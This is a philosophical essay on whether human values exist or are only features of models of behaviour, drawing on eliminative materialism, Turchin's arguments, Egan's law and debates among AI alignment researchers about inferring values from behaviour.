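# Do human values exist, or only in some models of human behaviour?

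## What does it mean to ask whether human values exist?

Human values, as AI researchers and some philosophers use the term, are the things a person cares about that seem to explain many of her choices. People constantly rely on the idea to explain each other's behaviour. Yet nobody has found an explicit record of values in a brain, and what a person does often fits several accounts of what she wants. Some writers conclude that values are only a convenient way of talking. Others think they are as real as most things people cite to explain behaviour.

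Ann is an ordinary case. She drinks black tea every morning, and she says that she wants to give up caffeine.

A physicist could in principle describe Ann's kitchen at seven in the morning by listing the positions and momenta of its particles and the forces between them. Given enough computing power, the physicist could use this description to predict that the particles in Ann's cup will soon be near those in her mouth, without using the words "tea", "morning" or "value". A neuroscientist would describe cells and circuits: some respond to the smell of the tea, some to the overnight fall in caffeine, and some move her arm. Neuroscientists do speak of cells that encode "subjective value", but they mean a firing rate that tracks how attractive an option is, which is much narrower than caring about one's health. A student of habits could be right nearly every day with one rule that doesn't mention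 anything Ann wants: when the kettle boils on a weekday, Ann makes black tea.

Ann's sister describes her differently, and hers is the first description in which it is useful to talk about values. She says Ann likes the warmth and the quiet, would like to sleep better, and thinks caffeine keeps her awake.

Each of these descriptions is a model of Ann, where a model is any description that predicts what she does. The models differ in their level of abstraction, which is how much detail they include, and in their ontology, which is the set of things and variables they use. The physicist's ontology includes particles and forces, while the sister's includes wants, worries and cups of tea. Since all the models describe the same woman in the same kitchen, we can reasonably ask whether the wants in the sister's model exist in Ann or only in the model.

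The success of the sister's model does not settle whether human values exist. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a 2011 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a robot programmed to roll forward, sweep its camera around and fire a laser at any patch that registers as blue enough. Anyone watching would say that it wants to rid the world of blue things. Alexander then puts it in a room where a grey projector throws a blue hologram. The robot fires at the hologram, to no effect, and leaves the projector alone. When fitted with a lens that swaps blue and yellow, it shoots at yellow things and does nothing about the lens. Alexander also adds a side module with human-level intelligence and teaches it how holograms work, but the robot keeps firing at the hologram. He calls it "a confusion of levels" to credit the robot with the goal of minimising blue, because that goal belonged to the people who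 built it.

One way to tell whether Ann resembles this robot is to see whether new information changes what she does. Suppose she hears of a decaffeinated tea that tastes the same, and switches to it. Her sister's model could have predicted that, unlike the rule about the kettle. If she instead agrees that switching is a good idea but keeps making the old tea for another ten years, her talk of giving up caffeine starts to look like the robot's supposed mission.

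In the discussion of *to what degree do we have goals*, a sequel to Alexander's essay, a reader raised a problem with treating people generally as such robots. The reader compared the idea with the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. If goals are only a convenient pretence, the reader argued, then beliefs are equally in doubt, and so is the search for truth about robots or anything else.

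### The vocabulary, by way of Ann

In this debate, a value is a fact about a person. If Ann values quiet mornings, that is true of her whether or not quiet mornings are good. The philosopher Catherine Wilson discusses a different question, which is whether things like knives and soups are themselves good or bad. She tries to picture a world of only particles and forces, but finds that she still judges a knife terrible and a soup delicious. Deciding that no soup is really delicious would not settle whether Ann values soup.

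Writers on AI often blur this distinction. In his November 2025 essay *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth warns against defining "human values" and "goodness" in terms of each other, because people use them differently. *Don't use the phrase "human values"* recommends dropping the phrase and naming what one means: one's own preferences, the preferences that most people share, those people would have after reflection, those that stay the same over time, or moral goodness. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle the question of existence, since one can still ask whether Ann has anything that counts as a preference she would keep after reflection.

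A preference ranks one option above another. *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* writes it as an ordering, A > B > C. At breakfast, Ann chooses black tea over rooibos, which economists call a revealed preference, but she says she prefers rooibos, which is a stated preference. Values are supposed to underlie preferences. If Ann values her health, that one value might explain why she takes the stairs, goes to bed early and speaks well of rooibos.

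How much further back is disputed. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) defines values as "systematic preferences", which makes a value something like a regularity among rankings. Ann certainly has values by that definition, since her rankings are regular enough. But saying that Ann takes the stairs because she systematically prefers healthy options adds little to the observation that she keeps taking them. Most people who speak of her values mean something in Ann that produces the pattern.

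The formal vocabulary comes from machine learning. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as moving through a set of states S and picking an action from a set A in each state. Her policy π is a function from S to A that specifies what she does in every state. Her reward function R gives each pair of state and action a number between −1 and 1 for how much she wants it.

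Suppose Ann has two states, an ordinary morning and a morning after a bad night, and two actions, drinking tea and drinking rooibos. Her policy is to drink tea in both states. One reward function gives tea 0.8 and rooibos 0.2 in either state, while another gives tea 0.1 and rooibos 0.9. The first fits her policy if she does what she wants. The second fits it equally well if habit always makes her act against what she wants. We can observe what Ann does, but we can't observe the values of R in the same way.

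That makes R a latent variable, a quantity that a model uses to explain what we observe but that nobody observes directly. That alone doesn't make R suspect. Wentworth points out in *The Pointers Problem* that trees and cars are latent variables too, since people infer them from light reaching the eye. He adds that the things people care about are themselves latent variables in their own models of the world. Ann, for example, infers her health from how she slept, how she feels on the stairs and what her doctor tells her. So Ann's value is a latent variable in her sister's model of Ann, and the health she values is a latent variable in Ann's model of the world. Ann's model may also be wrong. Wentworth's example is a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts; Ann might care about flushing out "toxins" that no chemist could identify.

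### Four questions that look like one

The question of existence proper is whether the word "values" refers to anything. Surprisingly few researchers who write about AI and human values have disputed outright that it does. In *What AI Safety Researchers Have Written About the Nature of Human Values*, Turchin and Denkenberger surveyed 22 authors up to the beginning of 2019 and found that most theories tended toward one of two positions, both of which assume that values exist. "Internalist" theories place values inside the brain, hidden but real. "Behaviorist" theories find them only in what people do, such as choosing or approving. In Ann's case, an internalist would look for a state in her brain that favours tea, while a behaviourist would treat her choice of tea, or perhaps her approval of rooibos, as both the evidence for the value and the value itself.

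A value can exist without being stable. Ann may care about caffeine at forty but not have cared at twenty, or care about it at home and forget it at the office. A value that lasted only a year would still have been real for that year. But values are meant to explain many choices, and something that changed with every cup would explain none of them. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* distinguishes a change in a person's values, which ageing or having children may bring, from a change in her beliefs about them, as when someone who thought she wanted power discovers that she is squeamish about trampling on others. The two are easy to confuse. If Ann goes a week without tea and hardly misses it, she may have stopped valuing it, or she may have discovered that she never valued it.

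Another question is whether a person has only one correct set of values. In one model, Ann values her tea and speaks against caffeine only to be polite, while in another she values being free of caffeine and drinks tea out of habit. Some further fact about Ann may determine which model is right. But both may be fair descriptions, with nothing to decide between them even in a complete physical description of the world. There would then be no single list of what Ann values, but it would not follow that she values nothing, just as a city still has neighbourhoods when two good maps divide it differently.

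The last question is whether anyone can find out what a person values. Even if a person's values exist, are stable and form one definite set, we might be unable to discover them. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx observes that people care about much more than their actions can demonstrate, so a machine would have to predict the rest from a small sample. In an example from *The Pointers Problem*, Ann hopes that people she will never meet are happy. Nothing she does affects them, so even a complete record of her choices would not show how much she cares. Asking her would help only partly because, according to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, people are unaware of relying on most of their values when they make decisions.

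These questions are easy to confuse. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) says in one sentence that values and preferences are not necessarily stable or easy to elicit. Both claims are true, but they are separate. A more serious mistake is to conclude that human values don't exist because we cannot find them, or because we find several different sets of them. We can safely infer only the reverse, that if human values don't exist, they cannot be stable, unique or discoverable.

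It can be hard to tell whether a person has no unique set of values or has one that cannot be discovered. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose an observer who knows a person's whole policy, and so would learn nothing from watching her further, but still cannot tell which reward function is hers. This could mean that her true reward function is hidden, or that there was never a single one to find. Which interpretation one accepts depends on what one thinks a value is.

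### Three answers, and why they began to matter

Eliminativists about values hold that human values do not exist. They think talk of what Ann values is a rough summary of her habits, moods, social pressures and circumstances, and that a serious account of her should describe those instead.

Others hold that values exist as patterns at some levels of description but not others. On this view, Ann's concern for her health is as real as her habit of drinking tea, although neither appears in a list of her particles.

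The remaining answer, which Wentworth's essays develop, is that a person's values lie within their own model of the world. The things in Ann's model, such as her health or a good night's sleep, determine what she cares about. An outsider who ignores that model may be unable to say what her values are about.

Philosophers could leave the question open, but this became harder for engineers once researchers proposed that machines should learn human values by watching people. In inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that goes back to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, a program observes behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. Armstrong and Mindermann explain that researchers often prefer this to copying a policy when the machine has to outperform people or work in new surroundings. A household robot that copied Ann's policy would keep making her black tea even if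 there were decaffeinated tea on the shelf. If it had learned her reward function instead, it could notice the decaffeinated tea and make that, provided that she has a reward function and the robot has inferred it correctly.

Most of the later literature does not address this question. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started from four much-cited papers on training AI systems with human feedback, gathered 576 papers that cite them, and kept the 94 that give values a central place. Of these, 79% neither define nor describe values, 82% use preferences as a proxy for values, and 53% treat values as static. The last figure is the least reliable, because pairs of annotators agreed on that question only 51% of the time, compared with 85.5% on whether a paper works with preferences or with principles. The four starting papers also cover closely related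 methods, so the sample represents research in that area better than it represents all writing on AI and values.

A paper doesn't need a definition of human values if it claims only to fit a model to preferences. One of the four starting papers states, in a passage that Smart and colleagues quote, that its training aligned GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the researchers and their labellers, and not to any broader notion of human values. Those preferences can be a good or bad sample of human values only if the broader notion refers to something.

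## What is the case that human values do not exist?

Turchin and Denkenberger took the variety of theories in their survey as a sign that human values are hard to define. In his own 2019 essay, Turchin went further and argued that human values do not exist. He thinks they are useful descriptions of behaviour that people mistake for real objects.

Turchin denies that values exist in the specific sense assumed by researchers who want a machine to learn them. According to him, these researchers assume that each person has a finite and stable set of data about her motives. They expect it to predict her choices, to be much simpler than a full copy of her brain, and to be morally good. They also assume that the right procedure would find only one such set. Turchin thinks that people instead act under the combined influence of their situation, habits, moods, unconscious desires and chance, and that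 we use "values" as shorthand for this.

Someone could reject every assumption on that list and still believe that Ann cares about her health, so we need to know how much each of Turchin's arguments rules out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, by the philosopher William Ramsey, compares light with demons. When physicists identified light with electromagnetic radiation, they revised many beliefs about light, but nobody concluded that it did not exist. Demons were once used to explain schizophrenia and Tourette's syndrome, but nothing in modern accounts of those conditions resembles a malevolent spirit. Weeds exist even though botanists have no use for the category, which depends on what gardeners dislike. If human values do not exist, they must be like demons, in that nothing in an accurate account of human behaviour resembles them.

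### Turchin's five arguments

Turchin holds that values could exist only if we could pinpoint a region of the brain that contains them explicitly, as rules, and he thinks there is no such region. Some brain areas deal with reward, but he says a value also includes a concept of what the reward is for. He compares a person to an artificial neural network trained on text, which reproduces patterns in that text although no single neuron holds a rule for any of them.

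If Turchin is right about the brain, values are not stored as separate items, but people could still have them. The network in his comparison has a measurable inclination to write in a certain way. Similarly, Ann has an accent, though no surgeon could find its rules listed anywhere in her brain.

Philosophers have had much the same argument about beliefs. In 1990 William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that if human memory spreads each piece of information over many connections, as some neural networks do, then no distinct structure in the head stands for any particular belief, and that this would be a reason to deny that beliefs exist. Some critics replied that a careful enough analysis could still identify which stored information is causally active. Others replied that the ordinary idea of belief never required distinct structures. The second reply seems to apply even better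 to values, since Ann's sister has no opinion about how Ann's brain stores her concern for her health.

Turchin's next argument is that values predict behaviour poorly. He cites experiments in which hurry or social pressure changed what people did, whatever they claimed to value. He also points out how little we learn when somebody says "I like poetry". She might write poems for an hour a day, read Homer every week, or read only what her girlfriend writes.

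If values predict behaviour poorly, that may be because they are one weak influence among many, or because people describe them badly. Gravity alone is a poor guide to where a falling leaf will land, but it still pulls on the leaf. In one of Turchin's own examples, he imagines that a strong desire for cake and a strong inclination to diet cancel out, so he does nothing. An observer would see no sign of either value, but the example makes sense only if he has both.

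If knowing what Ann cares about never improved a forecast based on her habits and surroundings, that would count against the existence of her values. Turchin doesn't claim this. He supposes, as an illustrative guess, that a set of preferences might predict about 80% of a person's choices. He thinks this would be enough for a company deciding how many red T-shirts to make, but would fail in extreme cases, such as a mother forced to choose which of her children will live. He is objecting to the description's limited range, because it fails where an AI system would most need it.

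Another argument, from Turchin, is that different ways of finding out what people value need not agree. We can ask people, watch what they do, look at their emotions or, in our own case, inspect our thoughts. For example, Ann speaks well of rooibos but drinks black tea, and may feel both pleasure and guilt as she drinks it. Turchin adds that deciding which of these reveals her true values involves an assumption about what matters, as well as facts about Ann.

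The disagreement might mean that some of the methods are faulty, or that they measure different things. If a bathroom scale shows that Ann has gained weight and a tape measure shows that her waist has shrunk, both can be right. So this argument casts doubt on the assumption that each person has a single set of values. It would cast doubt on whether values exist at all only if the methods gave unrelated answers about almost everything, which they don't. For example, most people say they dislike being burned, avoid it, and are upset when it happens.

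In 2011, Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote about AI and human motivation, asked whether humans want things at all. He began with an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. When they described a programme as saving 200 people, 72% of one group chose it. Only 22% of another group chose a numerically identical programme when told that 400 people would die. Muehlhauser connected this with vision, in which the eye discards absolute brightness and passes on differences from the local average. Some brain cells seem to encode value in a similarly relative way. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, he concluded that behaviour often depends on how someone frames the options, and not on a desire for a particular state of affairs.

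One reader objected that vision is a strange comparison, because in vision the brain correctly ignores the change in lighting and keeps track of the object. In the experiment, people instead responded to the wording and lost track of the outcome. That is good evidence that many of them had no settled preference between the two programmes. But the wording could influence them only because they cared whether strangers lived or died. Muehlhauser's evidence suggests that their values are vague or badly applied, but it depends on their having at least one value.

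Turchin also argues that values cannot be separated from the rest of the mind. A person can delete a music file or give it to somebody else, but can't do this with a love of poetry, which depends on their memories, their language and what they take poetry to be. He thinks that anyone who tried to write down such a value in full would end up reproducing the whole brain. Values also restrain each other. A fox in a henhouse kills every chicken, he says, because it never evolved a way to stop. A human appetite could likewise become dangerous if a machine pursued it without the other appetites and bodily limits that normally restrain it. *Ethics is not geometry*, a post on the same forum, similarly holds that if you extract a set of propositions from one agent and build a new agent to use them in a different environment with "improved" logic, you can't claim that the new agent has the same values.

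This is probably Turchin's most useful argument for engineers, but it is a weak argument that values don't exist. If Ann had a limp, it couldn't be separated from her leg or given to her sister, but it would still slow her down. If the premise is true, we should expect any short list of Ann's values to be incomplete, and worry about a machine acting on that list alone.

Finally, Turchin suggests that a human being is a process with some of the features of an agent, which different observers can describe in different ways. He compares humans to a mountain with several summits, which can count as one mountain, two or three, depending on how finely we look. He contrasts this with a program written to pursue a particular utility function (a rule that scores outcomes), which has that function whether or not anyone observes the program.

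But the observer's influence over the mountain is limited. Suppose a surveyor counts a summit as a separate mountain only if the ground drops at least 100 metres before it rises to the next one. She may find one mountain where a colleague with a 10-metre rule finds three. Each chose a rule, and the ground then determined the count. If people are like this, there may be several correct accounts of what Ann values. That would not show that she has no values, which would require every account to be equally correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about inferring rewards from behaviour concerns an observer who makes no assumptions about how people plan, so it may not show this either.

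Turchin also appeals to the medieval dispute over universals, or general ideas such as redness. He says that the nominalists, who believed that only individual things are real, won. Philosophers still dispute this. And if being a general idea were enough to make values unreal, mountains would be unreal too.

### Could talk of values go the way of alchemy?

So none of the five arguments makes values look like demons, but a more ambitious argument in philosophy might. Eliminative materialists argue that beliefs, desires and other mental states, as common sense understands them, do not exist. The best-known defence of this view, Churchland's *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), begins by claiming that our everyday understanding of each other is a theory, which it calls folk psychology.

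Like other theories, folk psychology has laws. One of them is roughly that if someone wants a result, believes an action will bring it about, and can take that action, she will, unless she has conflicting desires or prefers another way. Churchland compares such laws with those of physics, though they relate propositions, such as "I will sleep well tonight", rather than numbers, such as a force or a mass. If these are the laws of a theory, the theory could be false, and we might have no desires, just as there turned out to be no crystal spheres carrying the stars.

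Churchland makes three complaints about folk psychology's record. It explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory, or how a fielder catches a ball on the run. It has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, and people used to apply it much more widely, attributing anger to the wind and jealousy to the moon. It also remains separate from the physical sciences, which increasingly fit together. He concludes that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination, but says the evidence supports no stronger conclusion. The position still has defenders, such as Tümkaya (*In defence of Churchland-style eliminative materialism*, 2022).

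If there are no desires, then presumably there are no values either, since values are supposed to influence us largely by giving us desires. Churchland's argument would then support Turchin's case against values, but it would also count against Turchin's proposal to replace values with wants, because Churchland expects a better theory to remove wants too.

Churchland's complaints apply to values unevenly. Nobody uses Ann's values to explain how she sleeps or catches a ball, and as the philosophers Terence Horgan and James Woodward replied to Churchland, a theory can be incomplete without being radically false. The complaint about 25 centuries of stagnation is hard to apply to values, because Turchin himself calls "human values" a relatively new idea that appears only in some psychological theories, though Churchland could answer that only the label is new. His complaint about isolation applies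 best. If neuroscientists one day explain Ann's choices fully, and nothing in their explanation plays even roughly the part that we assign to her values, that would be a good reason to say that she never had any.

Churchland has a serious reply to the many people who would say that neuroscience looks at the wrong level of detail and that values belong to a more abstract description. He argues that the same respectable-sounding defence would have protected alchemy, a terrible theory. Alchemists believed that spirits, one of which they called mercury, gave metals their shine and made them melt. Churchland imagines a clever alchemist who sees modern chemistry coming. She says that "ensouled by mercury" simply means being disposed to shine, to melt when heated, and so on, and that alchemy describes an abstract level of organisation that chemistry can't replace.

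Churchland is right that saying values exist at another level is not enough to save them. One also has to show that describing people in terms of values is useful at that level. But alchemy was replaced by a theory that already existed and worked better. In 1981 Churchland had no such replacement for folk psychology, only sketches whose "lack of actual substance" he asked readers to indulge. In one sketch, a future science describes a person's mental state as a solid shape in a space of four or five dimensions, and a sentence she sincerely agrees with is like a flat shadow of that shape. Churchland counts this as elimination, but he also says that the shadow carries significant information about the shape. If Ann's remarks about her health were shadows of that sort, we might just as well conclude that her values exist and are more complicated than her words, which would make them more like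 light than like demons.

Critics often say that eliminative materialists refute themselves, since anyone who asserts that there are no beliefs must presumably believe it. Paul Churchland answers with a parallel that he credits to Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, a believer in "vital spirit" could have argued that a sceptic, if right, would have no vital spirit, so he would be dead and his words would mean nothing. That argument assumes the theory in dispute, and so does the accusation about beliefs.

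A similar exchange about wanting appears on *Humans aren't agents*, a forum page about what a machine should learn if people lack consistent goals. One contributor says that a person who wanted nothing would have no reason to build an AI system, or to avoid building one. Churchland could dismiss that in the same way, but another of the contributor's arguments is harder to dismiss because it doesn't assume that wants exist. The contributor argues that people who merely responded to stimuli would not spontaneously write a book about control theory, the study of systems that steer themselves by feedback. A model of human beings, even one that replaces wants with something else, therefore has to account for the people who make models. The contributor expects any model that can do so to treat at least some of them as agents.

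### Goals that only seem to be there

We sometimes credit things with goals they don't have, such as the robot in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*. Someone determined to defend the claim that the robot has a goal could revise that goal, perhaps to reducing whatever its present visual system registers as blue, except for holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve by adding a bend for every stray data point. The robot's short program already accounts for everything it does, so he calls it "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer".

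The question is whether people are like that. In the discussion of the essay, the researcher Wei Dai imagined a different robot that behaves the same way but does have a goal. It pictures the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and rates blue cells as bad. The real world contains no such cells, so it is unclear what this robot wants. Another participant replied that we can ask people what they want, unlike robots, and that they may answer that they would like a wiser version of themselves to decide. Someone else then imagined a robot that gives the same answer and goes back to shooting at blue things.

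A good answer is not enough. *Human wanting* says that someone who deeply wants a thing uses whatever new knowledge and skills she gains to bring it about. This supports the test that Ann passes if she hears of decaffeinated tea and switches to it. She may fail the test for some of the other things that she or other people believe she values. The robot gives us good reason to check each claim about what she values, but no reason to expect all of them to fail.

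Gordon Worley, another writer on AI alignment, has a more general doubt. He suspects that "value" is a confused concept. He thinks people use the word to refer to something real but have grouped the wrong things together. He would rather redefine values as patterns of habit or action.

A critic objected that people who worry about their values changing usually have idealised values in mind, meaning what someone would care about if she knew more and had thought it through. A good argument that changes Ann's mind about what matters may bring her closer to her idealised values, but a cosmic ray that changes the same opinion by damaging her brain does not. Worley answered that he is even more suspicious of idealised values. They are further from anything that happens in Ann, and he suspects that they are an artefact of our reasoning with no clear counterpart in the world. He might be right, but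 Ann would still care about things now.

### What Turchin keeps

Turchin accepts more than his conclusion suggests. He says that descriptions of values are not arbitrary, because they match reality at some natural levels, such as what people say about their preferences. If Ann says at noon that she prefers rooibos, in his view that stated preference unequivocally exists, at least at noon. His doubts are about "true values", the deeper source that is supposed to produce such statements.

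One researcher who doubts that human values exist gives the example of being offered tea or coffee. He says he has no preference until someone asks. He then makes one up on the spot, perhaps by imagining a large coffee and a small tea, and what he imagines depends on how the other person phrases the question. Another researcher replied that his tastes, his general liking for pleasure, and his views on how to make such choices might already determine which he prefers. Both could be right about different people. Someone who has drunk black tea for years, for example, probably doesn't invent a liking for it each morning.

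Another reader challenged Turchin with cases that hardly depend on the question. The reader wrote that at almost any moment, he doesn't want to be suddenly injured, to be accused of something that would make all his peers hate him, or to have someone he loves die. Nearly everyone would agree, in nearly all circumstances. He thought a machine could learn this much, and that a partly aligned system that only kept people from fates worse than death would not be the worst outcome.

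Turchin replied that it would be hard to write a full and safe list of such preferences. He is surely right, which is why researchers hoped that machines would learn the list themselves. But the reader had not promised a full list. A few widely shared and stable preferences are enough to show that "human values" refers to something, even if they leave out most of what makes one person's life different from another's. They do not show that each person has a complete, consistent and morally good set of values, which is the claim Turchin meant to deny.

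Turchin suggests replacing values with wants and commands. You know when you want something, whereas you may have a value without knowing it. A want also goes away for a while once you satisfy it. He can tell from his cat's meows whether she wants food, an open door or a cuddle, but working out her values would take many assumptions. For AI systems, he would rather rely on commands and the norms that societies have already written down, such as laws. A machine could then bring him tea without killing his cat or filling the universe with teapots. He also recommends more work on methods that don't use the idea of human values, such as modelling whole brains, limiting what AI systems can do, or confining them so that they cannot act freely on the outside world ("boxing"). He concludes that the idea of human values should be replaced with something better, or at least used very cautiously.

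Turchin's proposed replacement for values still seems to depend on them. He writes that values generate wants and wants generate commands, which gives values a causal role. Wants can also conflict over the course of a day. At seven in the morning Ann wants black tea, but by evening she is worried about sleeping and wants to give up caffeine. Turchin uses the term "meta-values" for cases like this, meaning values about one's other values, and describes willpower as the ability to enforce them. If Ann's household robot followed only her wants and commands, it would have to act on her want for tea at breakfast, despite her wish the evening before to give up caffeine.

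## If the world "adds up to normality", must human values be real?

Adding up to normality is the principle that a correct deeper theory must reproduce what we already observe. The phrase comes from Greg Egan's science fiction novel *Quarantine*. Members of the forum LessWrong, including the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, also call the principle Egan's law. It looks like a quick answer to anyone who denies that human values exist. Whatever scientists discover about the brain, Ann will go on turning down late films because she wants to sleep well, so it seems her values must still exist.

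The standard examples come from physics. As Ravid, Yudkowsky and PeerInfinity note in *Adding Up to Normality*, apples didn't stop falling when general relativity replaced Newton's mechanics. Einstein described gravity as a curvature of space and time rather than a force, but both theories had to predict that apples fall, because people had already seen it happen. Similarly, quantum mechanics describes Ann's teacup in terms she wouldn't recognise, but it is the same cup and still holds tea. Cups exist even though physicists don't mention them, so we can't infer that values are missing from the world just because physicists don't mention those either.

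Yudkowsky has also used the principle to reassure people. His essay *Living in Many Worlds* concerns an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. This can make a person's choices seem pointless, since other versions of her will choose differently. According to a critical forum post, also called *Adding up to normality*, Yudkowsky relies on Egan's law to argue that readers needn't worry about what the theory implies for choice, personal identity or free will. One commenter on the post thinks that someone who decides many worlds make it useless to wear a seat belt has probably made a mistake somewhere.

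Ravid and colleagues mention a weaker version for ethics: a theory of ethics should generally explain why we shouldn't eat babies, not why we should. It is presumably weaker because people have been wrong about right and wrong more often than about falling apples. It also concerns what is good, while the question here is what Ann cares about. But the seat belt example still applies. If Ann read that human values don't exist and stopped bothering to sleep, she would be making the same sort of mistake, because whatever made her go to bed early last week is still there.

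The argument that values are real goes further than this. It has four steps:

1. People pursue things, give up some of them to get others, and regret losing them.
2. A correct theory of people must reproduce what we observe about them.
3. So a correct theory of people must reproduce the pursuit, the trade-offs and the regret.
4. So human values are real.

The second step is the principle itself, and the third follows from the first two. The fourth follows from the third only if we add that nothing except values could produce this behaviour, which an eliminativist denies.

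Someone who regrets a thing surely cares about it, so if the first step says that Ann feels regret, it reports more than anyone observes. We see Ann close her laptop at ten, and we hear her say that she shouldn't have had coffee at four. When we call this regret, we are already explaining her words by something she cares about. The principle protects the first step if it covers only what Ann does and says, but then it doesn't lead to values. A first step that includes real regret leads to values easily, but an eliminativist can reject it without denying anything we have seen or heard.

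The critical post makes a similar point with a stick that looks bent in water. People have observed this many times, but a correct theory denies that the stick is bent and has to explain only why it looks that way. The post's author concludes that a theory could likewise explain why we seem to have free will while denying that we do. If so, Egan's law can't show that free will or values survive.

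The post also considers a stricter version of the law, in which every sentence *a* of ordinary language has a counterpart α in the correct theory, and *a* is true if and only if α is true. Even this strong requirement wouldn't settle anything about Ann. "Ann values her health" would have the same truth value as its counterpart, but we would have to find out by other means whether they were true or false.

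### Temperature and phlogiston

People used thermometers long before they knew about molecules. Physicists later worked out that the temperature of a gas, measured from absolute zero, is proportional to the average energy of motion of its molecules. This explained what people already knew about temperature. Faster molecules pass more energy to the liquid in a thermometer, so the liquid expands and rises. When hot gas mixes with cold gas, collisions even out the energies, so the temperatures even out too. Nearly everything people had believed about temperature turned out to be roughly right, and nobody concluded that temperature didn't exist. Philosophers call this a reduction of temperature to molecular motion.

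Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that anything that could burn contained a substance called phlogiston, which escaped during burning. They thought a candle under a jar goes out because the air in the jar can't absorb any more phlogiston. This was a reasonable theory, but it had trouble explaining why metals gain weight when they burn. Antoine Lavoisier explained burning as combination with oxygen from the air. On his account, the candle goes out because too little oxygen is left, and the metal gains weight because oxygen has joined it. Chemists kept all the observations and dropped phlogiston, which makes this an elimination.

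Before Lavoisier, a chemist could have used the same form of argument as the one about values to conclude that phlogiston exists, because things burn, candles go out under jars, and a correct theory must reproduce these facts. That conclusion is false even though the premises are true, so arguments of this form are unreliable.

Rob Bensinger, in *Reality is weirdly normal*, accepts Egan's law but warns against reading it in this way. The law, he says, must allow for eliminations as well as reductions, and a correct theory will explain how our beliefs arose without necessarily validating them. One of his examples is the argument that time obviously flows, so science will eventually show that time is not at all like space. He answers that the "normality" in the law is the world as we encounter it, and doesn't include our beliefs about it, however strong. In the discussion that follows, he says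 that qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red, might be an illusion, but that a finished theory would then have to explain the illusion.

An eliminativist about values must therefore explain both what Ann does and why she, her sister and nearly everyone else find it so natural to describe her behaviour in terms of what she cares about.

A defender of Egan's law in the discussion of the critical post points out that the stick looks bent but doesn't feel bent. If it also felt bent, we would conclude that water bends sticks. We can check Ann's values in a similar way. If she says she cares about sleep, turns down late films, buys thicker curtains when a street lamp goes up outside, and is cross with herself after a bad night, then we have several kinds of evidence that agree, whereas her word alone could mislead us. But this is ordinary evidence about Ann, and we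 could collect it without Egan's law.

### Granny wants a beer

The same defender says that if an otherwise true theory implied that he didn't exist, he would assume he had made a mistake in his reasoning. That seems sensible, but it depends on more than the need to explain appearances. It also depends on his judgement that he is more likely to have made a mistake than not to exist.

The philosopher G. E. Moore used such comparisons as a method. Idealists had argued that there are no material objects. Moore inferred that, if they were right, he had no hands. But a valid argument for that conclusion would show only that either he had no hands or at least one premise was false. So he asked which was more plausible, that he had hands or that all the premises were true. He had seen and felt his hands throughout his life, whereas the premises included abstract claims that merely seemed right to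 some philosophers. He therefore rejected the argument without finding out which premise was false.

William Lycan uses the same method in *A Particularly Compelling Refutation of Eliminative Materialism*. He thinks that everyday claims, such as that Granny would like a beer and expects to find one under the sofa, are more plausible than the philosophical premises of any argument against them. Eliminative materialists reply that they rely on neuroscience, not just philosophy. Lycan accepts that science can overturn common sense, as it did when astronomers showed that the earth moves. But he argues that no scientific finding implies by itself that nobody has ever wanted anything, and that a philosophical premise is also needed to connect the finding to that conclusion.

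This is a good reply to Turchin's argument that values don't exist because the brain contains no explicit record of them. The argument depends on the premise that people care only about things their brains record separately. Most of us are much surer that Ann cares about her health than that this premise is true.

Churchland's comparison with alchemy is less effective here. Lycan says the method protects only the sort of belief that every normal person holds every day, such as that the sun is shining. Beliefs about alchemy and phlogiston were never like that.

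Lycan also discusses an objection from Ann Wilbur MacKenzie. Suppose linguists discovered that "she believes it will rain" means, in part, that she has a live turtle in her brain. Since nobody has a turtle in her brain, it would follow that nobody believes anything, and the argument for this would contain no philosophical premise. Lycan replies that the more plausible a definition of belief is, the harder it is for scientists to show that nothing fits it. It is plausible that people who believe something tend to say so, other things being equal, and it is hard to imagine an experiment showing that nobody has this tendency. A claim about what is in her brain would be easier to refute, but it is not plausibly part of what "believes" means.

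This reply works less well for values than for beliefs. Values, as ordinarily understood, are supposed to explain many of a person's choices, and psychologists can test whether they do. If people who said they valued honesty turned out to be no more honest than anyone else, in any situation, we would have good reason to doubt that they valued it, even without a controversial theory of the mind. Lycan's argument is therefore strongest for simple claims, such as that Ann wants tea or would hate to be burned. It gives much less support to the claim that she has a stable and consistent set of values, which hardly anyone takes for granted in everyday life.

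Lycan suggests a compromise that fits values fairly well. Physicists found that a granite boulder is mostly empty space, so in one sense it isn't solid. But it is still hard, and it isn't hollow. Science has made us distinguish being solid in this everyday sense from being completely filled with matter. Lycan says that science may one day make us draw a similar distinction for "believe", though he thinks no argument has done so yet. The case for drawing it now is stronger for values. Ann can care about her health in the everyday sense even if she has no complete and consistent ranking of everything that might happen.

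### How wrong can we be about values before there are none?

Values might exist even if much of what people believe about them is false. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, a 1991 paper about beliefs and desires, the philosopher Stephen Stich argues that such mistakes don't imply that the thing they are about doesn't exist. He had earlier defended eliminativism himself, but now thought its supporters had overlooked a question about reference, the relation between a word and the things it picks out.

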